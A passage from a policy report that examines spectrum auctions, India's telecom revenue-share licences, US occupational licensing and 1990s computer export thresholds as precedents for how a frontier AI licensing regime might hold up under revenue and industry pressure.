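Congress was also willing to spend auction proceeds before the auction took place. In December 2024 it let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion from the Treasury for the equipment programme and ordered an auction to repay the loan. The FCC repaid it after the June 2026 sale, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that "Betting on the success of Auction 113 was a sound investment", but weak bidding would have left the loan unpaid.

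The July 2025 law restored the FCC's authority to auction spectrum and requires it to auction 300 megahertz, including at least 100 in the upper C-band within two years. NTIA must find another 500 megahertz among the frequencies federal agencies now use. TV Technology's *Carr Applauds Restoration of FCC Auction Authority* reported an early revenue estimate of as much as $88 billion. The final estimate, in the Congressional Budget Office's *P.L. 119-21, Section 40002, Spectrum Auctions* (2025), was $85 billion by 2034, with $81.3 billion from renewing the general authority and $3.7 billion from giving priority to 600 megahertz of specified frequencies.

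About three-quarters of the money is due after 2030, with a peak of $22.2 billion in 2032. The budget office said it could not predict which bands the FCC would sell or when, and that receipts could be higher or lower than its estimate. If sales fall behind, a later Congress will face a gap in a budget that this one agreed, and will have a reason to press for more frequencies to be sold.

The legal limits on considering revenue in regulation have also proved narrow. In 2002 the FCC auctioned some rural mobile licences that two companies had first applied for in the late 1980s, when lotteries were still in use. The companies complained that the FCC had admitted new bidders to raise the price. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in *Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Ginsburg, 2003) because the limit they relied on applied only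 to payment terms. The FCC was therefore free to consider revenue when deciding who could bid. The 2025 law goes further. The FCC still may not choose a band's use based on revenue, but the head of NTIA, a separate agency, must now consider how to maximise net proceeds when choosing which federal frequencies to give up, before they reach the FCC.

### The military and other existing users

Most of the frequencies that mobile operators want already have users. The longest dispute concerned the band from 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, which the armed forces use for radar. Congress argued over how much of it could move to commercial use, whether military and commercial users could share it, and how much say the Defense Department should have. Moving an agency to other frequencies takes years of technical study, and the agency may have to rebuild or replace essential equipment. Congress has required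 auctions of certain federal bands to recover 110% of the estimated moving costs, but even with that money, a radar may not work as well on other frequencies.

The aviation sector had a similar complaint, because aircraft altimeters use frequencies just above the upper C-band. In 2024 Congress ordered an audit of how the Federal Aviation Administration passes on safety concerns when the government reallocates spectrum.

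The armed forces won substantial protection in 2025, when Congress excluded the disputed radar band and the frequencies from 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz from the restored auction authority. That range covers about four-fifths of one of the largest blocks reserved for federal agencies. Mondaq's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Passes* said these limits steer policy away from some of the most heavily contested federal frequencies. The president must also withdraw any other band from the plan if he judges that national security requires it.

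So the need for revenue did not override every objection. The Defense Department had influence in Congress and could point to specific equipment that a sale would disrupt. Civilian users have less protection, and the FCC expects to meet its July 2027 deadline for the upper C-band. Law360's *FCC To Kick Off Upper C-Band Auction In Wireless Biz Boost* reported in November 2026 that the agency was ready to proceed.

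### NextWave and payment by instalments

In 1996 the FCC auctioned the C block, a set of mobile licences reserved for smaller companies. To help them compete, it let the winners pay 10% at the start and the rest over ten years. Net winning bids came to $10.1 billion, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*, compared with $7 billion for a larger pair of blocks a year earlier. NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 of the licences.

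Instalments encourage high bids because a bidder can walk away if the market falls. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. A bidder paying cash would offer at most $100 million. A bidder who pays 10% of its bid, B, now and can abandon the licence later breaks even when

½ × (150 − 0.9B) = 0.1B

which gives B ≈ $136 million. If the licence proves valuable, the bidder pays the balance, and if not it loses only $13.6 million. Leaving interest aside, the government still gets $100 million on average, provided that it can take the licence back after a default and sell it for $50 million. If it can't, it has accepted an inflated bid and carries the loss.

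Spectrum prices fell after the auction, and several winners could not raise money. Hazlett notes that the FCC relaxed the payment schedule in 1997 to prevent widespread defaults, after some companies had declared bankruptcy. This was the commitment problem again, since a regulator that sells licences on credit would rather ease the terms than see its buyers fail. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC declared NextWave's licences cancelled and auctioned them again, along with others, in a sale that ended in January 2001 with bids of nearly $17 billion.

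In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave by eight votes to one. American bankruptcy law forbids a government agency to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has failed to pay a debt that the bankruptcy court could discharge. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for cancelling the licences, because payment showed that a licence was held by the company that valued it most. The court held that the FCC's motive made no difference if non-payment triggered the cancellation. NextWave kept the licences and later sold much of its spectrum to larger operators for billions of dollars.

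NextWave's licences had gone largely unused for years. Because the FCC had lent NextWave the purchase price, it was also a creditor, and the law that protects debtors limited its power to revoke the licences. The ruling still allowed the FCC to cancel a licence for reasons other than unpaid debt, such as interference. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring full payment before it grants a permit.

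The FCC has since been firmer with defaulters, though this left some frequencies idle for years. In an auction that began in 2014, two companies won more than 700 of 1,611 licences. The FCC refused them the discounts meant for small businesses, and they defaulted on 197 licences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* recounts. The courts upheld the FCC's decision. The FCC (2026) finally sold the idle frequencies in the June 2026 auction, to repay the loan for removing Chinese equipment.

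### India's revenue share

India began licensing private mobile operators in the 1990s for fixed annual fees. The companies had bid more than their early revenues could support, and many fell behind on payments. In 1999 the government let them pay a share of their revenue instead. It charged 15% at first and later cut the rate in steps to 8%.

Under a fixed fee, the operator bears the risk of a bad year. Under a revenue share, the government's income rises and falls with the operator's, which makes default less likely but gives the government a stake in the operator's growth. A revenue share also requires both sides to agree on what counts as revenue. If a company earns 100 rupees from phone calls and 20 from rent and dividends, an 8% share is 8 rupees under a narrow definition and 9.60 under a broad one. Indian operators and the telecoms department argued over the definition of "adjusted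 gross revenue" for well over a decade. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted the government's broad definition, and the operators became liable for years of arrears, plus interest and penalties that exceeded the original sums.

A separate dispute in India concerned how the government chose its licensees. In January 2008 the telecoms ministry issued 122 licences first-come, first-served, at a low price set in 2001, and changed the cut-off date for applications during the process. The Supreme Court cancelled all 122 in February 2012 and ordered the government to auction the spectrum. India could therefore revoke permits on a large scale, but a court had to do it.

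The arrears were harder to enforce. Vodafone Idea, one of three large private operators, could not pay, and its collapse would have left two. In 2021 the government offered operators a delay of up to four years on the disputed dues and let them pay the resulting interest in shares. Bharti and Tata took the delay but not the share option, according to IANS's *AGR dues of telcos stand at Rs 1.41 lakh crore* (2026). Vodafone Idea used both, and later converted some of its spectrum debt into shares as well. The Pioneer's *Vodafone Idea gets Rs 26.8 crore DoT notice* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government held about 49% of the company, in exchange for more than 520 billion rupees of dues. The private Birla Group still manages it.

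In March 2026 Indian operators owed 1.41 trillion rupees in disputed revenue dues, nearly half of it from Vodafone Idea. On 30 April the government cut the company's frozen dues by 27%, from 877 billion rupees to 640 billion. The cut followed an audit that the Supreme Court had required to correct calculation errors, so at least part of it may reflect sums the company never owed. Business Today's *Vodafone Idea share price targets* (2026) gives a broker's estimate that the company still owed 1.31 trillion rupees in deferred payments for spectrum.

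The telecoms department still enforces Vodafone Idea's licences. On 31 July it demanded 268 million rupees, about 0.04% of the reduced dues, because the company had allegedly failed to build its network as fast as its 2022 licences required. But if the government cancelled a major licence, it would destroy the value of its own shares in the company and much of its chance of being repaid.

State-owned banks may soon have money at risk too. In November, Vodafone Idea expected to finalise a loan from them within the quarter, according to Business Standard's *Vodafone Idea in advanced talks with PSU banks for funding, says CEO* (2026). Later that month, it gave up some spectrum in Mumbai but asked to keep its expiring frequencies elsewhere until the next auction, according to Business Standard's *Vi opts against Mumbai spectrum renewal, seeks extension in other circles* (2026). The government,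 which is the company's regulator, creditor and largest shareholder, must decide whether to grant that request.

India's share of revenue weakened enforcement once the unpaid bills had grown so large that the government could not collect them without ruining the licensee. The worry about the American revenue share on AI chips is that it could lead the regulator to grant approvals it would otherwise refuse on safety grounds, which did not happen in India.

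### Which parts of the regime lasted

Spectrum auctions have proved durable. In the United States they survived the C-block defaults and a lapse of more than two years, and dozens of other countries now hold them. Licence holders support the system because it protects what they bought. American law gives auction buyers no special right to renewal, but the Congressional Budget Office describes their licences as renewable indefinitely. Holders of free licences have defended theirs just as hard. Broadcasters argued in the 1980s that fees would break a long-standing bargain with the government, and Congress later exempted from auction the digital television licences it gave to existing stations.

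Conditions on who may hold a licence and what they may do with it have been less durable. The FCC reserved the C block for small companies, but opened many of the licences to larger bidders when it re-auctioned them. It also once prescribed the technology and services of mobile operators, but has since let them choose.

Economists who favour auctions would not call this a failure. Coase thought selling licences would achieve little if the FCC still dictated how to use them, and he wanted owners to be free to change the use as technology changed. Hazlett and his co-authors complain that the United States has granted too few flexible licences. They estimate, by a rule of thumb, that auctions have saved the country about $17 billion in economic losses. They also warn that auctions may worsen scarcity if the government keeps releasing too little spectrum.

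The reply is convincing for rules about technology and services, because the FCC kept the limits on power and location that prevent interference. Users of one shared American band, for example, must still keep their signals away from certain military sites. The reply is less convincing for the small-business rules, which had a separate purpose that flexible use does not serve.

The limits on interference probably lasted because licence holders want them enforced. When a neighbour transmits too strongly, an operator loses calls, knows roughly whom to blame and complains to the FCC. An AI developer, by contrast, loses nothing it can measure when a rival skips a safety test before training a model, and may never find out that it happened.

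## Occupational licences

Licensed professionals, like mobile operators, want the state to enforce their licences, because unlicensed rivals take their customers. Partly because of their support, state legislatures rarely repeal an occupational licence, and budget pressure tends to keep these licences in place. The evidence that they protect the public is much weaker than the evidence that they last.

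### How a state licenses an occupation

State law governs most occupational licences in the United States. A statute imposes the requirement and usually creates a board that writes detailed rules, admits applicants and disciplines licensees. Under a milder system called certification or title protection, anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use the title.

Colorado's new rules for funeral workers are typical of occupational licences. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Regulate Mortuary Science Occupations* (2024), a funeral director must graduate from an accredited mortuary school, pass part of a national examination, complete a year of workplace learning, pay a fee and pass a criminal record check. People already in the trade can get a provisional licence with 4,000 hours of experience. Licence holders must take six hours of further training to renew.

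A state official runs the Colorado scheme, but in most states and occupations a board of practitioners runs licensing. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, identified all 1,790 state licensing boards and read the statutes that set their membership. For 1,515 of them (85%), the law requires a majority of members to hold a current licence in the field. About 78% of the boards can write rules.

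Licensing boards generally fund themselves through the fees they charge licensees. These are user fees in form, but the licensees who pay them often control the board.

The share of American workers who needed a licence rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to 29% by 2008, according to estimates by the labour economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* gives a lower figure, with 21.6% of employed people holding a licence in 2025. The gap is probably due to differences between the surveys, since the Bureau began asking about licences only in January 2015. The White House's *New Data Show Roughly One-Quarter of U.S. Workers Hold an Occupational License* (2016) reported the Bureau's figure for that first year as just over 22%, so coverage has been roughly flat for a decade.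 It varies widely by field, from 71% of healthcare practitioners to 6% of people in computer and mathematical jobs.

### Eight repeals in forty years

*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found eight cases, over about 40 years, in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. It draws on the records of state legislative audit committees, the reports of an association of licensing regulators and other sources. Such records are scattered, so the paper may have missed some cases, but eight is very few compared with Allensworth's 1,790 boards. By comparison, the paper's figures on union decertification imply that American workers voted out about 200 unions a year in the 2000s.

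| Occupation and state | How the licence ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Naturopaths, Virginia | State ended it in 1972, with four licensees left | A 2011 bill to restore it failed |
| Private investigators, Colorado | State supreme court struck it down in 1977 | Voluntary licence in 2011, later compulsory, ended again in 2020 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | State abolished the board in 1979 | No known attempt to restore it |
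| Funeral directors, Colorado | Legislature repealed it in 1981 | Compulsory again from 2027 |
| Barbers, Alabama | State dropped it in 1983 | Compulsory again from 2013 |
| Watchmakers, Minnesota | Legislature repealed it in 1983, with fewer than 100 left | No known attempt to restore it |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | Legislature repealed it after a 1994 review | No attempt to restore it |
| Interior designers, Alabama | State court struck it down in 2004 | Title protection only |

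Courts ended two of the eight. At least three of the other six covered trades with few people left to object, such as Colorado's egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their contents and whose numbers were falling. Later laws reversed the two repeals that affected large and healthy trades, after 30 years for Alabama's barbers and 43 years for Colorado's funeral directors.

Practitioners led several of the efforts to bring licences back. The year after Colorado's private investigators lost their licence, they formed an association to win a new one. They said it would keep out "charlatans, liars, cheats and criminals" and help them access motor vehicle and court records. Licensed groups in neighbouring trades also took sides. Cosmetologists in Alabama supported licensing barbers, while Virginia's medical society opposed licensing naturopaths. Thornton and Timmons suggest that cosmetologists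 gain when barbers, who offer nearly the same service, also face limits on entry. Doctors would lose if a licence made naturopaths look more like doctors.

Colorado brought back licensing for funeral directors by a different route. State reviewers repeatedly advised against a new licence, finding no evidence that a board would improve oversight. Then several funeral homes mishandled remains, and the authorities found more than 190 decomposing bodies at one of them, in Penrose, according to *Can funeral directors operate without licenses in Colorado?* (Tingley, 2025). The legislature passed a licensing law by large majorities in 2024.

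Thornton and Timmons attribute the rarity of repeal mainly to lobbying by licensees, who, as Olson argued, organise more easily than their customers. They also describe a ratchet, an idea from the economist William White. A new licensing law usually exempts people already in the trade, so the supply of workers shrinks and wages rise only gradually, as those people retire. Repeal lets newcomers in at once. Licensees therefore lose more, and sooner, from a repeal than they gained from the original law. Tullock's trap applies as well. Nobody can resell a barber's licence, but a young barber has spent 1,000 hours or more in school to get one and would not recover that time after a repeal.

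Fiscal pressure helps preserve these licences. When an Indiana legislator proposed in 2012 to stop licensing barbers, cosmetologists and several other groups, critics said the state would lose more than $1 million in fees. The sponsor withdrew the bill after a week. Legislators in Florida, New Hampshire, Missouri and elsewhere also tried to end licences for a dozen or more occupations at a time, and by 2014 none had succeeded.

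Licensing requirements have been cut back more for work on the margins of an occupation than for its core work. Utah required people who braided hair for a living to hold a cosmetology licence, which took 2,000 hours of training. In 2012 a federal judge called this requirement "wholly irrational" for a woman who had learned African braiding in Sierra Leone, and the legislature then exempted braiders but kept the licence for cosmetologists. A federal appeals court likewise let a Louisiana monastery sell caskets, which the state had reserved for funeral directors, but the funeral directors' licence remained in place.

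### Sunset reviews

Since the 1970s about 36 states have passed sunset laws, under which a board or licence expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Before that date, officials review whether the public still needs it. Thornton and Timmons found that reviewers usually recommend renewal, and that when they recommend against it, legislatures usually ignore them. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature kept the licences each time. Maryland's reviewers advised against licensing foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012, and the state kept that licence too. The reviews take a lot of legislators' time, and about half the states that passed sunset laws have since repealed or suspended them.

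The main exceptions are in Colorado. Reviews there preceded the repeals of licences for funeral directors and egg candlers, and in September 2020 a sunset date ended the private investigators' licence for a second time. A 2014 law had made that licence compulsory (Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies, 2021). The legislature had voted with support from both parties to extend it for five years, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed the extension, citing a 2019 sunset review, according to The Center Square's *Polis vetoes pair of bills including one requiring new license plates* (2020).

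The governor could not have repealed the licence alone, but because it had an expiry date, he only had to block its renewal. If a frontier AI licence had an expiry date, its renewal could be vetoed in the same way, whether or not it was working.

### The teeth-whitening case

In North Carolina, dentists elect six of the eight members of the State Board of Dental Examiners, and hygienists elect a seventh. The governor appoints the last, who represents consumers. In the 2000s people without dental training began to whiten teeth, often in shopping malls, for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. Starting in 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers to stop. Many warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, although the state's law did not mention teeth whitening. The board also wrote to mall operators, and the newcomers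 left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, took action against the board and won in the Supreme Court in February 2015. States are normally immune from federal antitrust law, but the court held that a board controlled by people active in the trade shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the trade.

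Allensworth's count showed that the ruling could apply to most of the country's boards, and many lawsuits followed. Wolters Kluwer's *Slower Crony Capitalism* noted that some legislatures responded by adding a layer of oversight without changing the underlying rules. States also worried that board members would face ruinous damages, but the American Antitrust Institute (2017) found no support for this in the case law.

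The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compared dental boards before the ruling and ten years after it. No state had reduced practitioners' share of the seats, which averaged 85%, and Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had given them more. The foundation, which sues licensing boards, goes too far in saying that almost all dental boards violate the court's standards, since the ruling allows practitioners to run a board under real supervision. But its count suggests that the ruling did little to change who makes the decisions.

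Dentists in North Carolina still elected their own regulators in May 2026, according to Moran-Bates's legislative analysis *House Bill 1033* (2026). Under the bill, elected officials would appoint the whole board, though dentists would still hold six of its eleven seats. By the middle of that month, the bill had not moved beyond a House committee, according to the UNC School of Government's *Dental Board Reform* (2026).

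The board has nevertheless lost some power. In 2025 it proposed requiring every dental office to appoint one dentist to supervise the others. A state commission that reviews new rules unanimously rejected the proposal, according to the opinion article *The NC Dental Board is ripe for reform* (Petersen, 2026). The board had avoided that commission in the teeth-whitening dispute by sending letters instead of making a rule. In July 2026 the legislature also ended the board's power to approve contracts between dental practices and the companies that manage them (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Dental Practices & Investors After North Carolina Eliminates Pre-Approval*, 2026).

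A frontier AI board could easily have a similar membership, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. The court's test for supervision would be a reasonable starting point for such a board, regardless of what antitrust law required.

### The pandemic waivers

A doctor in the United States normally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, even for a video call. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, almost every state temporarily waived this requirement. New Jersey's programme alone admitted more than 30,000 health workers from other states, according to Rutgers Health's *Granting Temporary Health Care Licenses*.

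Most of the waivers lapsed. Healthcare Dive reported that Alaska and Florida let theirs end with their states of emergency, while Arizona made its waivers permanent. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What Eliminating Barriers to Interstate Telehealth Taught Us During the Pandemic* predicted that only about a dozen would outlast 2021. It also listed Arizona, West Virginia and Florida as states with permanent laws that let registered out-of-state doctors treat patients remotely.

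In 2020 the Texas dental board announced that dentists could not treat patients remotely, though no statute or rule prohibited it. The Pacific Legal Foundation sued, and the legislature then barred the board from imposing such a ban.

Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, used insurance claims to follow 55,845 pairings of a patient with an out-of-state clinician, in three states where the waiver expired in mid-2021 and five where it continued. The odds that the patient saw the clinician again in the following year were 24% lower where the waiver had expired, and 35% lower if the two were more than 200 miles apart. Expiry made no difference where the clinician already held a licence in the patient's state. But much out-of-state care continued after the waivers ended, some of it in breach of the restored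 licence requirement, perhaps because many clinicians did not know that the rules had changed.

That study measured access to care, so it cannot show whether the waivers put patients at risk. After Massachusetts suspended its rule that doctors must supervise nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training), Boston College researchers surveyed nearly 400 of these nurses about their working conditions. Only a quarter said the change had improved their work. Lasting changes in the law provide better evidence on quality. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that giving nurse practitioners more independence did not affect the quality and safety of care, although doctors' organisations have long argued that it would.

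States have also made it easier to use a licence from another state. By 2022, 30 states and the District of Columbia belonged to a compact that speeds up licensing for doctors from other member states, according to *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022). Arizona passed a broader law in 2019 that lets most new residents who are licensed in another state get an Arizona licence, and other states have since passed similar laws. A New Hampshire bill introduced in 2026 would allow temporary licences for out-of-state professionals in every regulated field, according to *SB 567 (2026)* (Citizens Count, 2026).

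Recognising other states' licences keeps the licensing requirement in place but gives those states part of the decision about who may practise. If a state must accept everyone its neighbours have approved, its own standards matter less than those of the most lenient neighbour.

### Protection for the public or for members

Economists agree more about the drawbacks of licensing than about what it achieves. Thornton and Timmons put the effect on wages at 10% to 15%. The Cato Institute's *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* presents estimates that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17% to 27% on average. Kleiner's estimates of price increases, quoted by RealClearPolicy, range from 5% to 33%, depending on the occupation and place.

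These figures don't show whom the licences serve. If training made workers better, they would also earn more and charge more, and some people would fail to qualify, but the higher prices might be worth paying. The answer depends on how much licensing improves quality, which is harder to measure than wages. Kleiner interprets the research as showing fairly small gains in quality.

The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild* argues that licensing boards mainly protect their members. It says states would largely agree on the rules if those rules addressed real dangers, yet they license different occupations and set very different requirements for the same one. This is some evidence, but states also disagree about speed limits and building codes, which no trade controls. The teeth-whitening case is stronger evidence, because the complaints were mostly about price and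 the Federal Trade Commission found ample evidence that the newcomers' service was safe.

The case for a licence is strongest where customers cannot judge the work themselves and a mistake is serious, as in surgery, and it is weak for hair braiding. Defenders of licensing can cite Colorado, where bodies decomposed in a funeral home that was not required to have a licensed director. But Colorado had gone without the licence for about 40 years, and one state's scandals do not show how often the same thing happens in licensed funeral homes.

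Dentists and barbers would defend their licensing rules even if the rules did not make customers safer. Support from AI laboratories could likewise keep a frontier licensing regime in force for decades, but it would not help a regulator that wanted to refuse one of them a permit.

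## Export licences for computers, encryption and satellites after the Cold War

Export licensing restricts American sellers but not their foreign competitors, so it doesn't protect licence holders from competition as a dentist's licence does. In the 1990s American makers of computers, software and satellites lobbied for looser rules. The Commerce Department charged no fee for licences, so the Treasury had nothing to gain, and the pressure came from exporters and their allies in Congress. Computer and software companies got most of what they wanted. Satellite makers won looser rules in 1996 but lost them in 1998, when Congress wrote the stricter rule into a statute that lasted until 2013.

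The computer controls are the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because exporters needed a licence only for machines above a measured speed.

### How the computer licence worked

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block each other's sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. American companies could therefore complain that a rival in another member country might make the sale they had lost.

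The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating came from a fixed formula, so exporters could work out in advance whether a machine needed a licence. A computer's speed on a real task might differ a good deal from its rating. In 1992 exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

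From January 1996 the level also depended on the buyer's country.

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Exporters needed no licence.
- Tier 2 included South America, South Korea and most of Africa. Exporters needed a licence only for very fast machines.
- Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The level was lower, and until 2000 it was lower still for military buyers.
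- Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and was under a virtual embargo.

### Seven rises and a new measure

Presidents raised the levels seven times between 1993 and 2002, and changed the measure in 2006.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 2,000, before there were tiers; cut to 1,500 in 1994 | Industry pressure and foreign competition |
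| October 1995 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Ordinary chips catching up |
| July 1999 | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Ordinary chips catching up |
| February 2000 | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Ordinary chips catching up |
| August 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers | Ordinary chips catching up |
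| January 2001 | Tier 2 joins tier 1. Tier 3: 85,000 | Buyers linking ordinary machines together |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | Expected new servers and foreign competition, after an industry request |
| February 2006 | Tier 3: 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | Foreign availability and a better measure |

Industry pressure is clearest in the first increase. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, reports that electronics companies lobbied throughout the 1992 election campaign and President Clinton's first year. A Sun Microsystems executive complained of losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers, and the administration said the change "leveled the playing field". The companies also had a technical case, because ordinary workstations had begun to exceed 195 MTOPS. The level fell only once, to 1,500 a few months later. Johnston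 attributes the cut to lobbying by the government's arms control agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Japan, the other main producer, had protested and would go no higher than 1,500.

The increases in the licensing thresholds from 1995 to August 2000 mostly followed the technology. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) said companies would soon sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS, a speed that had marked a computer as high-performance four years earlier. By August 2000, the processor in a standard personal computer was sixteen times as fast as when the 1995 rules took effect (White House, *Export Controls on Computers*, 2000). The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose only fourfold over the same period, so the civilian rule became stricter relative to an ordinary office computer. CCIA (2000), a trade association for the computer industry, called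 that February's increase a "temporary reprieve".

The last Clinton revision raised the licensing threshold further, to 85,000 MTOPS. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", because buyers could link ordinary machines into powerful clusters. The Defense Department judged that relatively unskilled people could reach the new threshold that way.

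A year later President Bush more than doubled the level, saying in the White House's *President Changes Export Controls on Computers* (2002) that the change would let American companies "successfully compete". *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the decision to a letter from an industry coalition. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the long-term market that mattered, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the level did not change.

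GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report had listed as makers of such servers and found that only Unisys was producing them. Commerce had received just 16 licence applications in 2001 for machines at or above the old level, and approved 15. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold none to China, Russia or India. Commerce had made no formal study of foreign availability, and its officials said industry had made its case informally. The other Wassenaar countries still had their level at 28,000, so American exporters now faced a looser rule than their competitors in those countries.

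This is the best evidence that lobbying moved the threshold. The industry's forecast may have been more premature than false, since some of the ten companies planned to make the servers in 2003 or later. The State Department accepted that the president's report had gaps but said clustering still made the machines impossible to control. The Wassenaar members agreed to the American level in December 2002.

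By then almost everyone thought MTOPS a poor measure. It ignored memory and the connections between processors, which often determine how fast a computer solves a real problem. The 2006 replacement counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights each processor by its type:

APP = Σ wᵢRᵢ

Here APP is adjusted peak performance, Rᵢ is the peak rate of processor i in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and wᵢ is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A cluster of ordinary processors therefore reached the 0.75 limit at 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops. The formula focused licensing more closely on unusual machines, but it also removed the requirement for others. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers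 with extensive conditions since 2002, and that 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75.

### Available abroad, or impossible to control?

American export law recognised foreign availability only when controlled countries could get goods of comparable quality from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The case for raising the computer levels relied on a looser idea, largely from a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University.

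That study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), examined whether anyone could keep track of the machines. It considered a computer's power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether the maker used resellers. It argued that once a computer has been on open sale for about two years, owners replace their machines and the maker no longer knows where the old ones go. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The October 1995 levels followed these findings.

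The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), set out the premises on which any such threshold depends. Some important military problems must need powerful computers, hostile countries must be able to make use of them, and the computers must have features that allow control. If U is the speed below which computers are uncontrollable and A is the speed a dangerous application needs, a useful threshold T must satisfy

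U ≤ T ≤ A

Commodity chips push U up every year. Once U passes A, no threshold can keep that application out of reach.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) accepted much of this reasoning but found little evidence for the numbers. The 1995 study did not calculate what control would cost or show that it was unaffordable. It also did not answer its sponsors' question about how countries of concern could use the machines, because the government had not collected the data. The study recommended collecting the data, but officials raised the levels without it.

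GAO then applied the legal test of foreign availability. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third gave figures that GAO could not use. A German company had sold a few machines to tier 3, while China, India and Russia built small numbers of weaker ones. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that the relevant measure was availability anywhere in the world, including American machines on the resale market.

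Commerce's argument about resale had some merit, but its test was partly circular. When American companies make most of the world's fast computers, each relaxation of export controls puts more of them on the world market, and that availability can then justify the next relaxation.

Cray, the American supercomputer maker, applied in 1990 to sell India a machine. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, and by then India had built its own machine and begun to market it. Supporters of trade called this a horror story. Johnston reports that their opponents said the delay had set back covert nuclear weapons work, and that India had to build a computer because nobody else would sell it one.

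Clustering was the harder problem for supporters of the licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the licensing threshold was 28,000. Operating a cluster took more skill than building one, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine. So the licence may still have slowed a weapons laboratory and made its work harder after it stopped denying the capability.

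### Notify Congress and wait

The 1996 rules left much of the screening to the seller. For computers below 7,000 MTOPS, an exporter decided for itself whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained computers from Silicon Graphics without a licence. Silicon Graphics said the buyer had told it the computers were for environmental science. A subsidiary of IBM later pleaded guilty to 17 counts over sales to another Russian weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine.

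Congress responded in November 1997 with a provision in the annual defence act, which worked as follows.

1. A company that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first.
2. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had ten days to object. If any of them did, the company needed a licence.
3. After delivery, American officials had to visit and check that the computer was where it should be.
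4. The president could raise the 2,000 level, but had to report to Congress on foreign availability, on all military uses of the newly freed machines and on the effect on national security. The new level took effect 180 days later.

In July 1999 Clinton raised the licence level for civilian buyers at once, but the delay kept the notification level and the military level from rising until 23 January 2000. Nine days later he announced the next rise. Congress found the wait too long and cut it to 60 days in October 2000. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), the following increase, sent to Congress on 19 January 2001, took full effect on 20 March.

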